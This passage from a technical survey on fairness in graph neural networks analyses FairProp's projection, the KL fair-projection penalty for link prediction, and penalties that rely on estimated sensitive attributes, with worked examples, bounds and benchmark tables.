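| 5 | 1 | 6 | 4.55 |

Both groups now average 4.05. A lender with a cut-off of 4.5 still accepts nobody in the first group, but it now accepts only one of the two borrowers in the second group, where it accepted both before.

The projection has no weights and works for any number of groups. It takes much less time than the propagation step before it. Because it is linear, gradients pass through it easily, so the perceptron learns initial vectors that work well after the shifts. A relaxed version lets the group means differ by up to a tolerance δ in each component of h and doesn't change components already within that tolerance. With three or more groups, this version only limits how far each group's mean can be from that of one reference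 group, so the means of two other groups can differ by up to 2δ.

FairProp can also shrink the spread within groups. For this it adds

λ Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_{v in k} ‖h_v − h̄_k‖²

to the objective, which pulls each node towards its group's mean by a share 2λ/n_k of the distance between them in each step.

Unlike FMP's objective, this one is convex and has a single minimum. Kariotakis and Konar prove that the steps converge to it if the step size η satisfies

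0 < η < 2 / (2 − γ + 2λ/n_min),

where n_min is the size of the smallest group. With APPNP's step size of 1, this becomes λ < γ·n_min/2. At the usual γ = 0.1, the variance term may therefore pull a node at most 10% of the way to its group's mean in each step.

Convergence can be slow. Without the variance term, the theorem guarantees only that each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most 1 − γ. FairProp uses ten steps, and 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so up to about 35% of the initial distance may remain. The constraint still holds, because every projection makes the group means exactly equal.

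### Projecting after every step

A single projection after the last step would also equalise the group means, by moving each group in APPNP's solution by a constant. Kariotakis and Konar instead project after every step because this finds the smoothest representation among those with equal group means.

For two groups and no variance term, they derive the difference explicitly. Let a be the vector with entries 1/n₀ for nodes in the first group and −1/n₁ for nodes in the second, and let Y be APPNP's solution. Projecting once gives

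Y − a·(aᵀY)/(aᵀa),

while repeated projection converges to

Y − Q⁻¹a·(aᵀY)/(aᵀQ⁻¹a), with Q = I − (1 − γ)S.

The factor Q⁻¹ spreads the correction along the edges, so nodes deep inside their own group move further than nodes with many neighbours in the other group.

They also argue that a single projection treats the smaller group badly, so that "a criterion imposed for fairness reasons is itself satisfied unfairly". Each group moves in inverse proportion to its size, so a group with a tenth of the nodes covers nine tenths of the distance.

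Repeated projection does not necessarily solve this problem. Suppose all nodes have the same number of neighbours and, within each group, the same share of neighbours from the other group. Then Sa is a multiple of a, so Q⁻¹a is too, and the two formulas give the same result. The smaller group still moves further, in the same proportion. The advantage of repeated projection depends on how unevenly the cross-group edges are distributed. Kariotakis and Konar illustrate this on a simulated graph with 40 nodes in one group and 240 in the other, where some of the 40 have many cross-group edges and the rest almost none. Their benchmark results omit a version that projects only once.

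### Equal means and equal rates

Equal mean representations across groups guarantee equal mean predictions only if the output is a linear function of the representation h. For a linear output Wh + b, the difference between two groups' mean predictions is at most ‖W‖·δ, where δ is the distance between the groups' mean representations. Kariotakis and Konar give this bound for node regression.

A classifier applies a cut-off, which is not linear. Suppose each group has three people and the model predicts "yes" for a positive score.

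| Group | Scores | Mean score | Mean probability | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 2, −1, −1 | 0 | 47% | 1/3 |
| A = 1 | −2, 1, 1 | 0 | 53% | 2/3 |

The groups' scores have the same mean and variance, but the parity gap is 33 points. The mean probabilities, which are computed by applying a logistic function to the scores, differ by only 5 points.

The example also contradicts the theorem in *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* that minimising the distance between mean representations is equivalent to minimising the parity gap. The inequality behind the theorem has an extra term, for the spread of the features, that does not vanish when the means are equal.

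FairProp's bound for node classification has a spread term as well. For two classes with a softmax, the difference in mean positive probability between any two groups is at most

(1/(2√2)) · (‖W‖·δ + 2·max_k √tr(W C_k Wᵀ)).

C_k is the covariance of h within group k, so tr(W C_k Wᵀ) is the total variance of that group's class scores. In the proof, each group's mean prediction differs from the prediction at its mean representation by at most an amount proportional to the group's spread, and the predictions at two groups' mean representations differ by at most an amount proportional to δ.

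The projection removes the first term, and the variance penalty is meant to reduce the second. If everyone within each group had the same scores, equal group means would give everyone the same prediction. The penalty can therefore destroy accuracy by turning the model into a constant predictor.

The bound allows large gaps at ordinary levels of spread. If both class scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group, it permits a difference of 50 percentage points even with equal means. It also applies only to probabilities, while ΔSP is computed from thresholded predictions. The bound therefore does not explain the small gaps in the experiments.

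FairProp's bound is still much tighter than the earlier one in *FairGAT* (2023), a method by Kose and Shen that lowers the attention weights of edges that contribute to the disparity. FairGAT's bound replaces the spread term with 2√n·Δ_z, where Δ_z is the largest deviation of any node's class score from its group's mean. The √n factor makes this term grow with the size of the graph. On a graph of 30,000 nodes with two classes, FairProp's spread term is at least 120 times smaller. FairGAT's bound would be uninformative on that graph unless every score lay within about 0.01 of its group's mean.

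For link prediction, the model scores a pair of nodes by a logistic function of their inner product, and the gap compares same-group pairs with cross-group pairs. If no vector is longer than Q, the bound for two groups is

(Q/4) · (δ + (2α₀ + 1)√tr(C₀) + (2α₁ + 1)√tr(C₁)),

where α_k is the share of same-group pairs that lie in group k. Earlier bounds applied to the inner product before the logistic function. For two nodes drawn independently, the expected inner product depends only on their groups' means, so with equal means it is the same for same-group and cross-group pairs. Only the curvature of the logistic function can then produce a gap. However, the bound averages over all pairs of nodes. Existing edges, which make up part of the pairs that the model has to score, connect nodes whose representations are related.

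### Node classification

Kariotakis and Konar compared FairProp without its variance term against APPNP and many fair graph learners, over 20 runs. The next table gives accuracy and ΔSP for some of these methods. FairSAD isolates information about A in a separate part of the representation, and FairGP is a graph transformer that divides the graph into parts. Dashes mark runs that needed too much memory or time.

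| Method | Credit accuracy | Credit ΔSP | Recidivism accuracy | Recidivism ΔSP | Pokec-z accuracy | Pokec-z ΔSP | Pokec-n accuracy | Pokec-n ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | 80.9 | 3.5 | 67.1 | 18.4 | 67.6 | 5.2 | 67.7 | 6.6 |
| FairProp | 80.8 | 0.4 | 66.8 | 3.5 | 67.2 | 0.7 | 67.3 | 0.2 |
| FMP | 81.2 | 3.5 | 69.8 | 19.1 | 65.8 | 3.9 | 65.3 | 1.7 |
| FairGNN | 79.9 | 2.9 | 54.0 | 10.8 | 53.9 | 5.0 | 52.8 | 4.4 |
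| FairGAT | 79.4 | 1.2 | 67.8 | 15.1 | 69.4 | 2.0 | 68.6 | 2.3 |
| FairSAD | 78.1 | 0.4 | 63.4 | 10.0 | – | – | – | – |
| FairGP | 81.6 | 3.3 | 68.0 | 6.4 | – | – | – | – |

FairProp has the smallest parity gap on every graph, tied with FairSAD on Credit, where FairSAD is about as accurate as a constant predictor. FairProp loses at most 0.4 points of accuracy compared with APPNP. On three graphs, it comes within a point of independence. On Recidivism, it reduces ΔSP from 18.4 to 3.5 points. The cut-off causes the remaining gap even though the groups' mean scores are exactly equal, as in the example with three people per group.

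The graphs differ from those with the same names in earlier experiments. Recidivism has 6,172 defendants and seven features, compared with 18,876 defendants in Agarwal and colleagues' Bail graph. Credit has 150,000 edges instead of 1.4 million. Recidivism and Credit both have exactly five edges per node, so Kariotakis and Konar probably linked each person to the five most similar others. On Pokec, the sensitive attribute is gender instead of region. Singer and Radinsky found that only 45% of Pokec edges connect users of the same gender, so the Pokec results are weak evidence of how FairProp handles strong group homophily.

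In this comparison, FMP's gap is smaller than APPNP's on Pokec-z and much smaller on Pokec-n, with accuracy about two points lower, but it equals APPNP's on Credit and is slightly larger on Recidivism. FairGNN's accuracy of 53 to 54% on three of the graphs is close to chance, while Dai and Wang reported about 70% on their version of Pokec-z. Kariotakis and Konar used each method's published settings where these existed. Those settings may not suit the new graphs and attributes, so FairProp's lead over the weaker baselines could be partly due to tuning. The comparison between FairProp and APPNP is more reliable because the two models share an architecture, but Kariotakis and Konar set γ to 0.3 on Recidivism and 0.1 elsewhere without explaining why.

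FairProp's projection also needs the group of every node whose label it predicts, information that most of its competitors do not have. A FairGNN model, for example, needs A only during training. Jiang and colleagues list the need for A at prediction time as a limitation of FMP too. Neither FairProp nor FMP can be used where a lender may not collect or use A for individual decisions. Two applicants with the same score before the projection can also get different decisions because they belong to different groups.

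Anyone who has A at prediction time could instead give APPNP a separate cut-off for each group, chosen to equalise the positive rates directly. This is the natural baseline, but the comparison does not include it.

### Link prediction and regression

The link prediction experiments use three citation networks, whose nodes are academic papers. The stand-in for a sensitive attribute is whether the number assigned to a paper's topic is odd or even, so the results test the method but not its effect on any social group. Gaps are on a scale from 0 to 1. FairAdj learns a fairer version of the edges, and FairWire adds a penalty based on sources of bias in the graph's structure.

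| Method | Cora AUC | Cora gap | Citeseer AUC | Citeseer gap | Pubmed AUC | Pubmed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | 0.908 | 0.031 | 0.885 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.081 |
| FairProp | 0.897 | 0.003 | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.942 | 0.003 |
| FairAdj | 0.915 | 0.019 | 0.888 | 0.013 | 0.969 | 0.050 |
| FairWire | 0.811 | 0.000 | 0.817 | 0.000 | 0.917 | 0.001 |

FairProp removes most of APPNP's gap and keeps at least 98% of its AUC. The methods with smaller gaps rank the pairs less accurately. Kariotakis and Konar found that the variance term could close the remaining gap, but only at weights so high that the AUC collapsed.

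A small gap in mean scores is weak evidence of fair rankings. If a model divided every vector by ten, each inner product would shrink by a factor of 100, and all scores would move close to 0.5. The gap would also shrink roughly a hundredfold, but the ranking and the AUC would not change.

In node regression, the projection acts on the predictions themselves, so the groups' mean predictions should in theory be equal. The next table gives the mean absolute error and the gap between these means. The target is a credit score for German Credit and the completeness of a user's profile for Pokec. Gender is the sensitive attribute throughout.

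| Method | German Credit error | German Credit gap | Pokec-z error | Pokec-z gap | Pokec-n error | Pokec-n gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | 0.404 | 0.089 | 0.199 | 0.091 | 0.199 | 0.152 |
| FairProp | 0.481 | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.199 | 0.000 |
| FMP | 0.558 | 0.074 | 0.204 | 0.096 | 0.201 | 0.154 |
| FnRGNN | 0.521 | 0.022 | 0.249 | 0.004 | 0.239 | 0.020 |

FairProp's gap is zero on all three graphs, and on Pokec this barely reduces predictive performance. The projection equalises the means over the whole graph, so a test set would still show small chance differences. The gap is exactly 0.000 in every run on German Credit, which has only 1,000 people, and this suggests that Kariotakis and Konar measured it over all nodes. FMP's failure here is unsurprising, because a softmax over a single output always equals 1, so its penalty has nothing to reduce.

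On German Credit, FairProp's error is 19% higher than APPNP's (0.481 versus 0.404). Relaxing the constraint lowers FairProp's error to 0.448. Shifting each group's finished APPNP predictions by a constant would also equalize the group means, with a smaller increase in error. The error would rise by no more than the average size of the shifts, which is at most half the 0.089 gap between the means, so it would be at most 0.404 + 0.089/2 ≈ 0.449. On this graph, a single projection at the end would apparently have worked better than training with a projection after every step.

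Equal means are also a weak target for regression, where independence requires the whole distribution of predictions to match across groups. *FnRGNN* (Park and Lim, 2025) therefore penalises differences in the full distribution, both in h and in the predictions. The paper also describes its edge reweighting as a way to reduce bias, but the formula lowers the weight of edges between groups. This makes each node's average depend more on its own group, which would normally strengthen group differences.

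In Park and Lim's experiments, matching only the means left the groups' predictions further apart than using no fairness method on three of four graphs. On Pokec-z, the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become the other, was 0.021 for the plain model, 0.060 with mean matching and 0.006 with all of FnRGNN's components. This pattern fits the theory, but the figures are unreliable. A Wasserstein distance can never be smaller than the difference in means, yet FnRGNN's mean gap on the same graph is 0.017, which is larger than its Wasserstein distance of 0.006. Park and Lim must have calculated the two measures on different scales or used a different distance from the one they define.

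### Separation

FairProp's reported results include neither true nor false positive rates, and Kariotakis and Konar leave equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, to future work. With a yes-or-no label and different base rates, the projection works against separation. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another group of equal size would repay a loan, and in both groups people who would repay average a score of 1 and people who would default average −1. The groups' mean scores are then 0.2 and −0.4. The projection lowers every score in the first group by 0.3 and raises every score in the second by 0.3, so people who would repay now average 0.7 in the first group and 1.3 in the second.

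Projecting within each true label would avoid this, but it would require Y for the nodes whose labels the model is predicting. A penalty in the training loss needs Y only for the training nodes. A version of FairProp for separation would have to estimate the missing labels, and errors in the estimates could differ between groups.

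## The fair-projection penalty for link prediction

In link prediction, FairProp compares the average score of same-group pairs with that of cross-group pairs. *The KL-Divergence between a Graph Model and its Fair I-Projection* (Buyl and De Bie, 2021) divides the pairs more finely and returns to a penalty in the training loss. The penalty measures how far the model's link probabilities are from the nearest set of probabilities that meets a chosen fairness criterion.

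### Fairness for pairs of nodes

A link predictor classifies pairs of nodes. The true label Y is 1 if the two nodes are linked. A pair's sensitive attribute is the combination of its two nodes' groups, so two groups give three types of pair. Suppose a website recommends friends among four women and six men.

| Pair type | Possible pairs | Mean score | Existing friendships | Mean score of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
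| Two women | 6 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Two men | 15 | 0.45 | 8 | 0.70 |
| A woman and a man | 24 | 0.35 | 10 | 0.70 |

Many papers use a "dyadic" version of independence, which merges woman-woman and man-man pairs into one type. In the example, the 21 same-group pairs have a mean score of 0.35, the same as the mixed pairs, so the dyadic parity gap is zero. Buyl and De Bie instead require the same mean score for all three pair types, and by that standard the gap is 0.35. Their version also gives both groups the same expected number of friends per person, whereas the scores in the example imply 2.4 friends per woman and 3.65 per man.

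Equal opportunity requires existing links of every type to have the same mean score. The gap is 0.50 with three types and 0.10 if the same-group types are merged. Separation also requires equal mean scores across types among unlinked pairs.

The base rate of a pair type is the share of its pairs that have a link, so group homophily is a difference in base rates. In the earlier graph of five borrowers, all four same-group pairs have a link, compared with one of the six cross-group pairs, so a perfect predictor would have a parity gap of 83 percentage points. Independence and separation therefore conflict most on graphs with strong homophily. The label Y = 0 is also less certain than in node classification, because some missing links are ones a recommender should find.

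### The closest fair distribution

Let h_ij be the model's probability of a link between nodes i and j, and suppose, as in most such models, that links are independent given these probabilities. For independence, a distribution p is fair if

Σ p_ij = d · N_t for every pair type t,

where the sum runs over the N_t pairs of that type and d is a common mean. The closest fair distribution is

h_F = the fair p that minimises KL(p‖h).

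This is called the information projection, or I-projection, of h. The constraints are linear in p, so the fair set is convex and there is exactly one closest distribution. It adds a constant λ_t to the log-odds of every pair of type t:

log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = log(h_ij / (1 − h_ij)) + λ_t.

For equal opportunity, only the pairs with existing links shift. The right constants maximise

−Σ log(1 − h_ij + h_ij · exp(λ_t)) + Σ λ_t · d · N_t,

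where the first sum runs over pairs and the second over pair types. The slope with respect to λ_t is the difference between d · N_t and the sum of the shifted scores, so the constraints hold at the maximum. The maximum value is the divergence KL(h_F‖h).

The next table shows a projection for four pairs, calculated with d equal to the model's mean score of 0.40.

| Pair type | Model's score | Closest fair score | Divergence |
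|---|---|---|---|
| Same group | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Same group | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Different groups | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Different groups | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The mean scores were 0.60 and 0.20 and are now both 0.40. All pairs of the same type get the same shift in log-odds, so the order within each type doesn't change.

### Training with the penalty

The training loss is

L = −log h(graph) + γ · KL(h_F‖h),

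where h(graph) is the probability that the model assigns to the observed links and non-links. For independence, each training step runs as follows.

1. Compute the model's link probabilities and the task loss.
2. Set d to the model's current mean score and treat it as a constant.
3. Find the best λ_t for the current model, starting from the previous step's values.
4. Update the model with one gradient step on L.

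With d and h_F held fixed in the last step, the gradient with respect to a pair's log-odds is

(h_ij − y_ij) + γ(h_ij − p_ij),

where y_ij is 1 if the link exists and 0 otherwise. The closest fair scores therefore act as a second set of labels, which training recalculates as the model changes. There is no discriminator to train, and the inner problem in step 3 is convex, so this method avoids the cycling that can affect adversarial training.

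In Buyl and De Bie's experiments, the independence penalty made training about 5 to 50 times slower. An exact projection uses every pair of nodes, which means 7.8 million pairs on a graph of 3,955 users, but they found that a fairly small sample of pairs gives a good estimate of the divergence.

### Criteria that fit the constraints

The method works with any criterion that fixes a weighted sum of link probabilities, as long as the weights do not depend on the model. Such criteria include equal opportunity, equal accuracy and both versions of independence. They also include equalised odds, which needs separate constraints for linked and unlinked pairs. All these constraints equalise mean scores, so they match the criteria exactly only if a system draws each link at random with the model's probability.

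The penalty cannot directly enforce predictive parity, which requires recommended links to be correct equally often in every group, because the number of recommendations depends on the model. *fairret* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023), a general version of the penalty for classifiers, makes the constraints for such criteria linear by requiring each group's rate to equal the model's current overall rate. In tests on tabular data, the KL projection worked well for independence and equal opportunity, but for criteria like predictive parity it usually increased both unfairness and ranking errors.

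Limits on the number of scores above a cut-off, or on positions in a ranking, are not linear in the probabilities either.

### The 2021 experiments

Buyl and De Bie tested the penalty on three graphs. Polblogs links 1,222 political blogs, with the party each blog supports as the sensitive attribute. ML100k links users to the films they rated and divides the users into seven age groups. Facebook links 3,955 users, with gender as the sensitive attribute.

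The experiments added the penalty to four models. MaxEnt matches each node's expected number of links to its actual number. Dot-Product learns a vector for each node and scores pairs by their inner product, and GAE computes these vectors with a GCN. CNE combines MaxEnt with the distance between learned vectors. The comparison also included Bose and Hamilton's adversarial filters and DeBayes, a version of CNE that uses group information during training so that the vectors don't have to contain it.

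All results are averages over ten runs with γ = 100. Each gap is the largest difference in mean score between pair types in the test set, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the highest AUC for distinguishing one pair type from the others by score, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The next table shows the results on Polblogs, where homophily is strong.

| Method | AUC | Parity gap | Opportunity gap | Group separation in ranking |
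|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNE | 0.962 | 0.077 | 0.226 | 0.679 |
| CNE, independence penalty | 0.882 | 0.010 | 0.151 | 0.577 |
| CNE, opportunity penalty | 0.959 | 0.064 | 0.043 | 0.651 |
| Dot-Product | 0.895 | 0.068 | 0.149 | 0.738 |
| Dot-Product, independence penalty | 0.745 | 0.003 | 0.032 | 0.570 |
| Dot-Product, opportunity penalty | 0.892 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.657 |
| GAE | 0.891 | 0.118 | 0.346 | 0.753 |
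| GAE, independence penalty | 0.775 | 0.002 | 0.031 | 0.583 |
| GAE, opportunity penalty | 0.865 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.648 |
| MaxEnt | 0.927 | 0.004 | 0.036 | 0.617 |
| MaxEnt, independence penalty | 0.925 | 0.004 | 0.033 | 0.617 |
| MaxEnt, opportunity penalty | 0.925 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.604 |
| DeBayes | 0.937 | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.615 |
| Adversarial filters, weight 100 | 0.789 | 0.058 | 0.096 | 0.626 |

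The opportunity penalty performed better. It reduced the opportunity gap for all four models on all three graphs and never lowered the AUC by more than 0.026.

The independence penalty reduced the parity gap on Polblogs to 0.01 or less, but it lowered the AUC of CNE, Dot-Product and GAE by between 0.08 and 0.15. Some loss is unavoidable when base rates differ this much. On ML100k, the penalty reduced the gap for CNE and MaxEnt but increased it for Dot-Product (from 0.024 to 0.034) and GAE (from 0.029 to 0.041). The Facebook gaps were at most 0.004 before any penalty, so that graph is a poor test of the independence penalty.

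In Buyl and De Bie's results for Polblogs, DeBayes cut the parity gap from 0.077 to 0.012, although they write that it did not improve fairness over CNE. It kept an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.882 for CNE with the independence penalty. DeBayes did not reduce the gap on the other two graphs. Its success on Polblogs may depend on the set-up, because *k-hop Fairness* (2026) reports a parity gap of 0.42 for DeBayes on Polblogs and 0.20 for a GCN.

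Recent comparisons of fair link predictors omit the projection penalty. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* tests six other methods on synthetic graphs, and Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, test four others on six real graphs. The 2021 experiments therefore remain the main evidence for the penalty in link prediction. *OxonFair* (2024) provides an outside test of the general version, but only on tabular data. On the Adult dataset, with the same neural network, the penalty gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and equal opportunity than a toolkit that also uses validation data.

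### What zero distance guarantees

If the penalty is zero, the model's distribution is identical to the closest fair distribution, so it meets the fairness criterion exactly on the pairs used to compute the penalty.

A small penalty gives a weaker guarantee. If the divergence averages ε per pair within a type, Pinsker's inequality puts that type's mean score within √(ε/2) of the target d. Guaranteeing that every type is within 0.01 this way requires an ε of at most 0.0002 in each. As with the random-sampler penalty, the total can be small even when a small group has a large gap, and pair types can be very small. If a group has a tenth of the nodes, pairs within it make up about 1% of all pairs.

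The guarantee also does not extend to other pairs. A model can give all its training links high scores, which closes the opportunity gap on those links, and still predict new links better for some pair types than for others. Buyl and De Bie report only test results, so the remaining gaps could come from poor generalisation or from a penalty that never reached zero. A recommender may score only a subset of pairs, such as friends of friends, and equal mean scores over all pairs do not ensure equal means within that subset.

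### Thresholds and top-k rankings

As in node classification, a cut-off can bring back a gap between groups even when their mean scores are equal. Suppose each row of the earlier projection table represents 1,000 pairs. The closest fair scores satisfy the independence constraint exactly, and a cut-off of 0.5 accepts half of each pair type. But a cut-off of 0.6 accepts half of the same-group pairs and none of the cross-group pairs. The first 1,000 recommendations would also all be same-group pairs.

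The last column of the Polblogs results shows that this matters in practice. MaxEnt had a parity gap of only 0.004 without any penalty, but its scores still distinguished one pair type from the others with an AUC of 0.617. Buyl and De Bie conclude that the parity gap is adequate because the two measures correlate overall, but MaxEnt is a clear exception. For the other three models, the independence penalty lowered this AUC considerably, to between 0.57 and 0.58.

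Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025), in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, propose a measure that takes rank into account. Let π be the shares of the pair types among the graph's existing links and π_k their shares among the top k recommendations. The measure, NDKL, is

NDKL = (1/Z) Σ KL(π_k‖π) / log₂(k + 1),

where the sum runs over the positions k in the ranking and Z is the sum of the weights 1/log₂(k + 1). Deviations near the top count most. Oldenburg and colleagues reproduced the main argument for it. Across settings with different mixes of the two same-group types, the dyadic parity gap hardly changed while NDKL varied widely. Buyl and De Bie's finer pair types would detect a difference in mean scores between those two types, but not a difference in rank when the means are equal.

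However, NDKL has a different target from independence. In the graph of five borrowers, four of the five links are within a group, so NDKL is lowest when about 80% of the recommendations at every depth are also within a group. Independence would require 40%, because four of the ten possible pairs are within a group. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a low NDKL only indicates that the model has not amplified the existing pattern, which may reflect past discrimination.

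### Unequal treatment within a pair type

Even if every pair type receives its fair share of recommendations, a few popular nodes can receive most of them. Subramonian, Sagun and Sun (2023), in *Networked Inequality*, prove that for a standard GCN with an inner-product score, the expected score of two nodes in the same group is roughly proportional to

√(d_i · d_j),

where d_i and d_j are the nodes' numbers of links within the group. The approximation requires groups with few links between them and well-connected members within them.

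They illustrate this with a network of researchers in computer science and education. Men in computer science average three links within their field, and women average 1.25. A man with three links would score √(3/1.25) ≈ 1.5 times as high as a woman with 1.25 when each is paired with the same potential collaborator. If the sensitive attribute is the field, the projection penalty can be zero despite this difference, because the penalty constrains only the average over all pairs in computer science.

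Linear constraints could address this case. Defining the groups by both field and gender would give four groups and ten pair types. Equal mean scores across all ten would give women and men in computer science the same expected number of links, though the number could still differ between individual women. A constraint on each node's expected number of links would also be linear, but it would require a separate λ for every node, and Buyl and De Bie did not test such constraints.

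## Penalties when sensitive attributes are missing or estimated

Every group penalty needs A for at least some nodes, but many people do not disclose it. Dai and Wang cite a survey in which only 14% of teenage Facebook users made their full profiles public. A designer can estimate the missing values, penalise only the nodes with known values, or train without A.

### FairGNN's estimator

FairGNN's discriminator works poorly if only a few nodes have a known sensitive value, so a separate GCN, the estimator, predicts A for the other nodes. In the original experiments, Dai and Wang trained it on 200 real values for each Pokec graph and 50 for NBA. Group homophily makes this feasible. Most of a Pokec user's friends, for example, live in the same region as the user. On a graph like Bail, which has hardly any homophily, the estimator would have to rely on the node features.

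Dai and Wang first train the estimator on the known sensitive attribute values. The discriminator and the covariance penalty then use the known values where available and the estimator's probabilities elsewhere. As printed, the joint objective also adjusts the estimator to lower the fairness penalties, so the penalties could fall because the estimates change, even if the predictions do not. An implementation can prevent this by treating the estimates as constants when optimizing the joint objective.

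On Pokec-z, a strongly homophilous graph, the estimator's AUC was 0.80. Replacing it with a perceptron that ignores the edges lowered the AUC to 0.69 but increased ΔSP only slightly. Training with only the known values, without an estimator, gave a much larger ΔSP. When Dai and Wang varied the number of known values from 200 to 3,000, ΔSP stayed low throughout with the estimator, but the version without it needed many more known values to become fair.

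### Random mislabelling and the measured gap

Let Â be the estimated attribute. FairGNN's guarantee assumes that Â is independent of h within each real group, meaning that the estimator's errors are unrelated to h. The distribution of h in an estimated group is then a mixture of its distributions in the two real groups, so

p(h | Â = 1) − p(h | Â = 0) = κ · [p(h | A = 1) − p(h | A = 0)],

where κ = P(A = 1 | Â = 1) − P(A = 1 | Â = 0).

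If κ is not zero, hiding the estimated attribute therefore also hides the real one, even if the estimator is poor.

When group membership is estimated, the measured gap in approval rates is smaller than the true gap if the estimator's errors don't depend on the lender's decision. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants in the first group and 30 of 100 in the second, and the estimator assigns 20% of the approved and 20% of the rejected applicants in each group to the other group. The estimated groups then have approval rates of 54% and 36%, so the measured gap is 18 percentage points instead of 30.

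| Estimated group | Really in group 0 | Really in group 1 | Approvals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Â = 0 | 80 | 20 | 48 + 6 = 54 | 54% |
| Â = 1 | 20 | 80 | 12 + 24 = 36 | 36% |

The true parity gap is 30 points, but the measured gap is 0.6 × 30 = 18 points because κ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The same formula applies to the opportunity gap if κ is calculated among people with Y = 1.

Unequal group sizes make the problem worse. With 900 applicants in the first group and 100 in the second, and the same error rate, the estimated second group would contain 180 people from the first group and only 80 from the second. The approval rates of the estimated groups would be 59.2% and 50.8%, so a true gap of 30 points would be measured as 8.4. A measured gap of 1 point would correspond to a true gap of about 3.6.

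Errors in the sensitive attribute also shrink the fairness penalty. With groups of equal size and 20% of the attribute labels wrong, a penalty on the difference in mean scores falls to 60% of its value. For small differences, a discriminator's penalty falls to about 36%, because it grows with the square of the difference. Both penalties are still lowest at independence, but they need a larger weight to have the same effect.

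*Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) describes the same effect for a method that adjusts a trained classifier. If half of the sensitive attribute values are flipped at random, every classifier looks fair, and the method generally leaves the classifier unchanged.

### Errors that depend on the graph

Separate parameters do not make the outputs of the estimator and the classifier statistically independent, because both networks compute their outputs from the same features and edges. Dai and Wang call the independence assumption "generally true" because the two networks share no parameters. However, a Pokec user whose friends mostly live in the other region is likely to get the wrong estimate, and message passing also moves this user's h towards the other region.

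The assumption is more plausible when the errors come from outside the graph, for example if people misreport their group at a fixed rate. It also holds if the estimator relies on information unrelated to the model's inputs within each group. Awasthi and colleagues give the example of predicting gender from height and job aptitude from grades. This is hard to arrange on a graph because a node's neighbours can affect both the estimated attribute and the model's prediction.

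Dependent errors can distort the measured gap in either direction. Suppose 80% of people in each group have friends mostly in their own group, the other 20% have friends mostly in the other group, and the estimator assigns each person to the group most of their friends belong to. If the lender approves 60% of people whose friends are mostly in the first group and 30% of the rest, the measured gap is 30 percentage points but the true gap is 18. The next table shows a case where the errors hide a gap instead.

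| Real group | Estimated group | Applicants | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 44 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 14 |
| 1 | 1 | 80 | 36 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 6 |

The lender approves 50 of every 100 people in each estimated group, so the measured gap is zero. In the real groups it approves 58 and 42 of every 100, a gap of 16 points. Training could move a model towards this pattern, because the penalty falls whenever the measured gap narrows, even if the only decisions that change are those about mislabelled people.

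A gap measured with estimated attributes can understate the true gap, by an amount that depends on the estimator's accuracy. If the groups are equal in size and the estimator has an error rate of e in each, the true gap can exceed the measured gap by at most 2e. This limit is 4 percentage points for an error rate of 2% and 40 points for an error rate of 20%.

Awasthi and colleagues prove a related result for their post-processing method. It never increases the gap in true or false positive rates if errors in A are independent of the original prediction within each group and label, and the two groups' error rates sum to at most 1. They also show that moderately violating the independence condition can make the corrected classifier less fair than the original. Their method uses the real A for each new decision.

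### FairGI's guarantee of equal opportunity

FairGI, which Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Fairness Divide*, introduced, extends FairGNN to equal opportunity. It keeps FairGNN's two penalties and repeats both among nodes with Y = 1. The added discriminator loss is

E[log D(h) | Â = 1, Y = 1] + E[log(1 − D(h)) | Â = 0, Y = 1],

and the added covariance penalty is |Cov(Â, ŷ | Y = 1)|. Another loss makes similar nodes within the same group have similar outputs. The graph, features and labels stay unchanged.

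Zhan and colleagues prove that the model satisfies equal opportunity if the added discriminator loss reaches its global optimum. The result also requires that, among nodes with Y = 1, the estimate of A is independent of h given the real A and contains some information about A. The proofs for both added penalties are the same as FairGNN's, restricted to positive labels.

Conditioning on the label removes one source of dependence between Â and h. If income helps to predict both A and loan repayment, for example, Â and h will be related within a group partly because both are related to Y. This link disappears among people with Y = 1. But these people still differ in their features and friends, which can affect both outputs, so the assumption remains doubtful whenever the estimator and the classifier use the same graph.

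Even with perfect estimates, FairGI would not enforce separation, because it never compares the groups among people with Y = 0.

The experiments used 200 known attributes on Pokec-n, 50 on NBA and 500 on Credit. FairGI's classifier is a graph attention network (GAT), so a GAT without penalties is the natural baseline. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
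|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n | GAT | 69.1 ± 0.7 | 1.4 ± 0.6 | 2.9 ± 0.5 |
| | FairGNN | 69.9 ± 0.3 | 0.9 ± 0.4 | 2.0 ± 1.1 |
| | FairGI | 68.9 ± 0.6 | 0.6 ± 0.4 | 0.8 ± 0.3 |
| NBA | GAT | 70.8 ± 3.7 | 11.9 ± 8.9 | 16.7 ± 10.6 |
| | FairGNN | 73.0 ± 2.1 | 1.2 ± 0.4 | 0.6 ± 0.4 |
| | FairGI | 73.1 ± 1.8 | 0.4 ± 0.3 | 0.6 ± 0.3 |
| Credit | GAT | 70.9 ± 1.8 | 16.0 ± 2.4 | 16.0 ± 2.8 |
| | FairGNN | 73.4 ± 0.2 | 3.9 ± 0.1 | 3.5 ± 0.3 |
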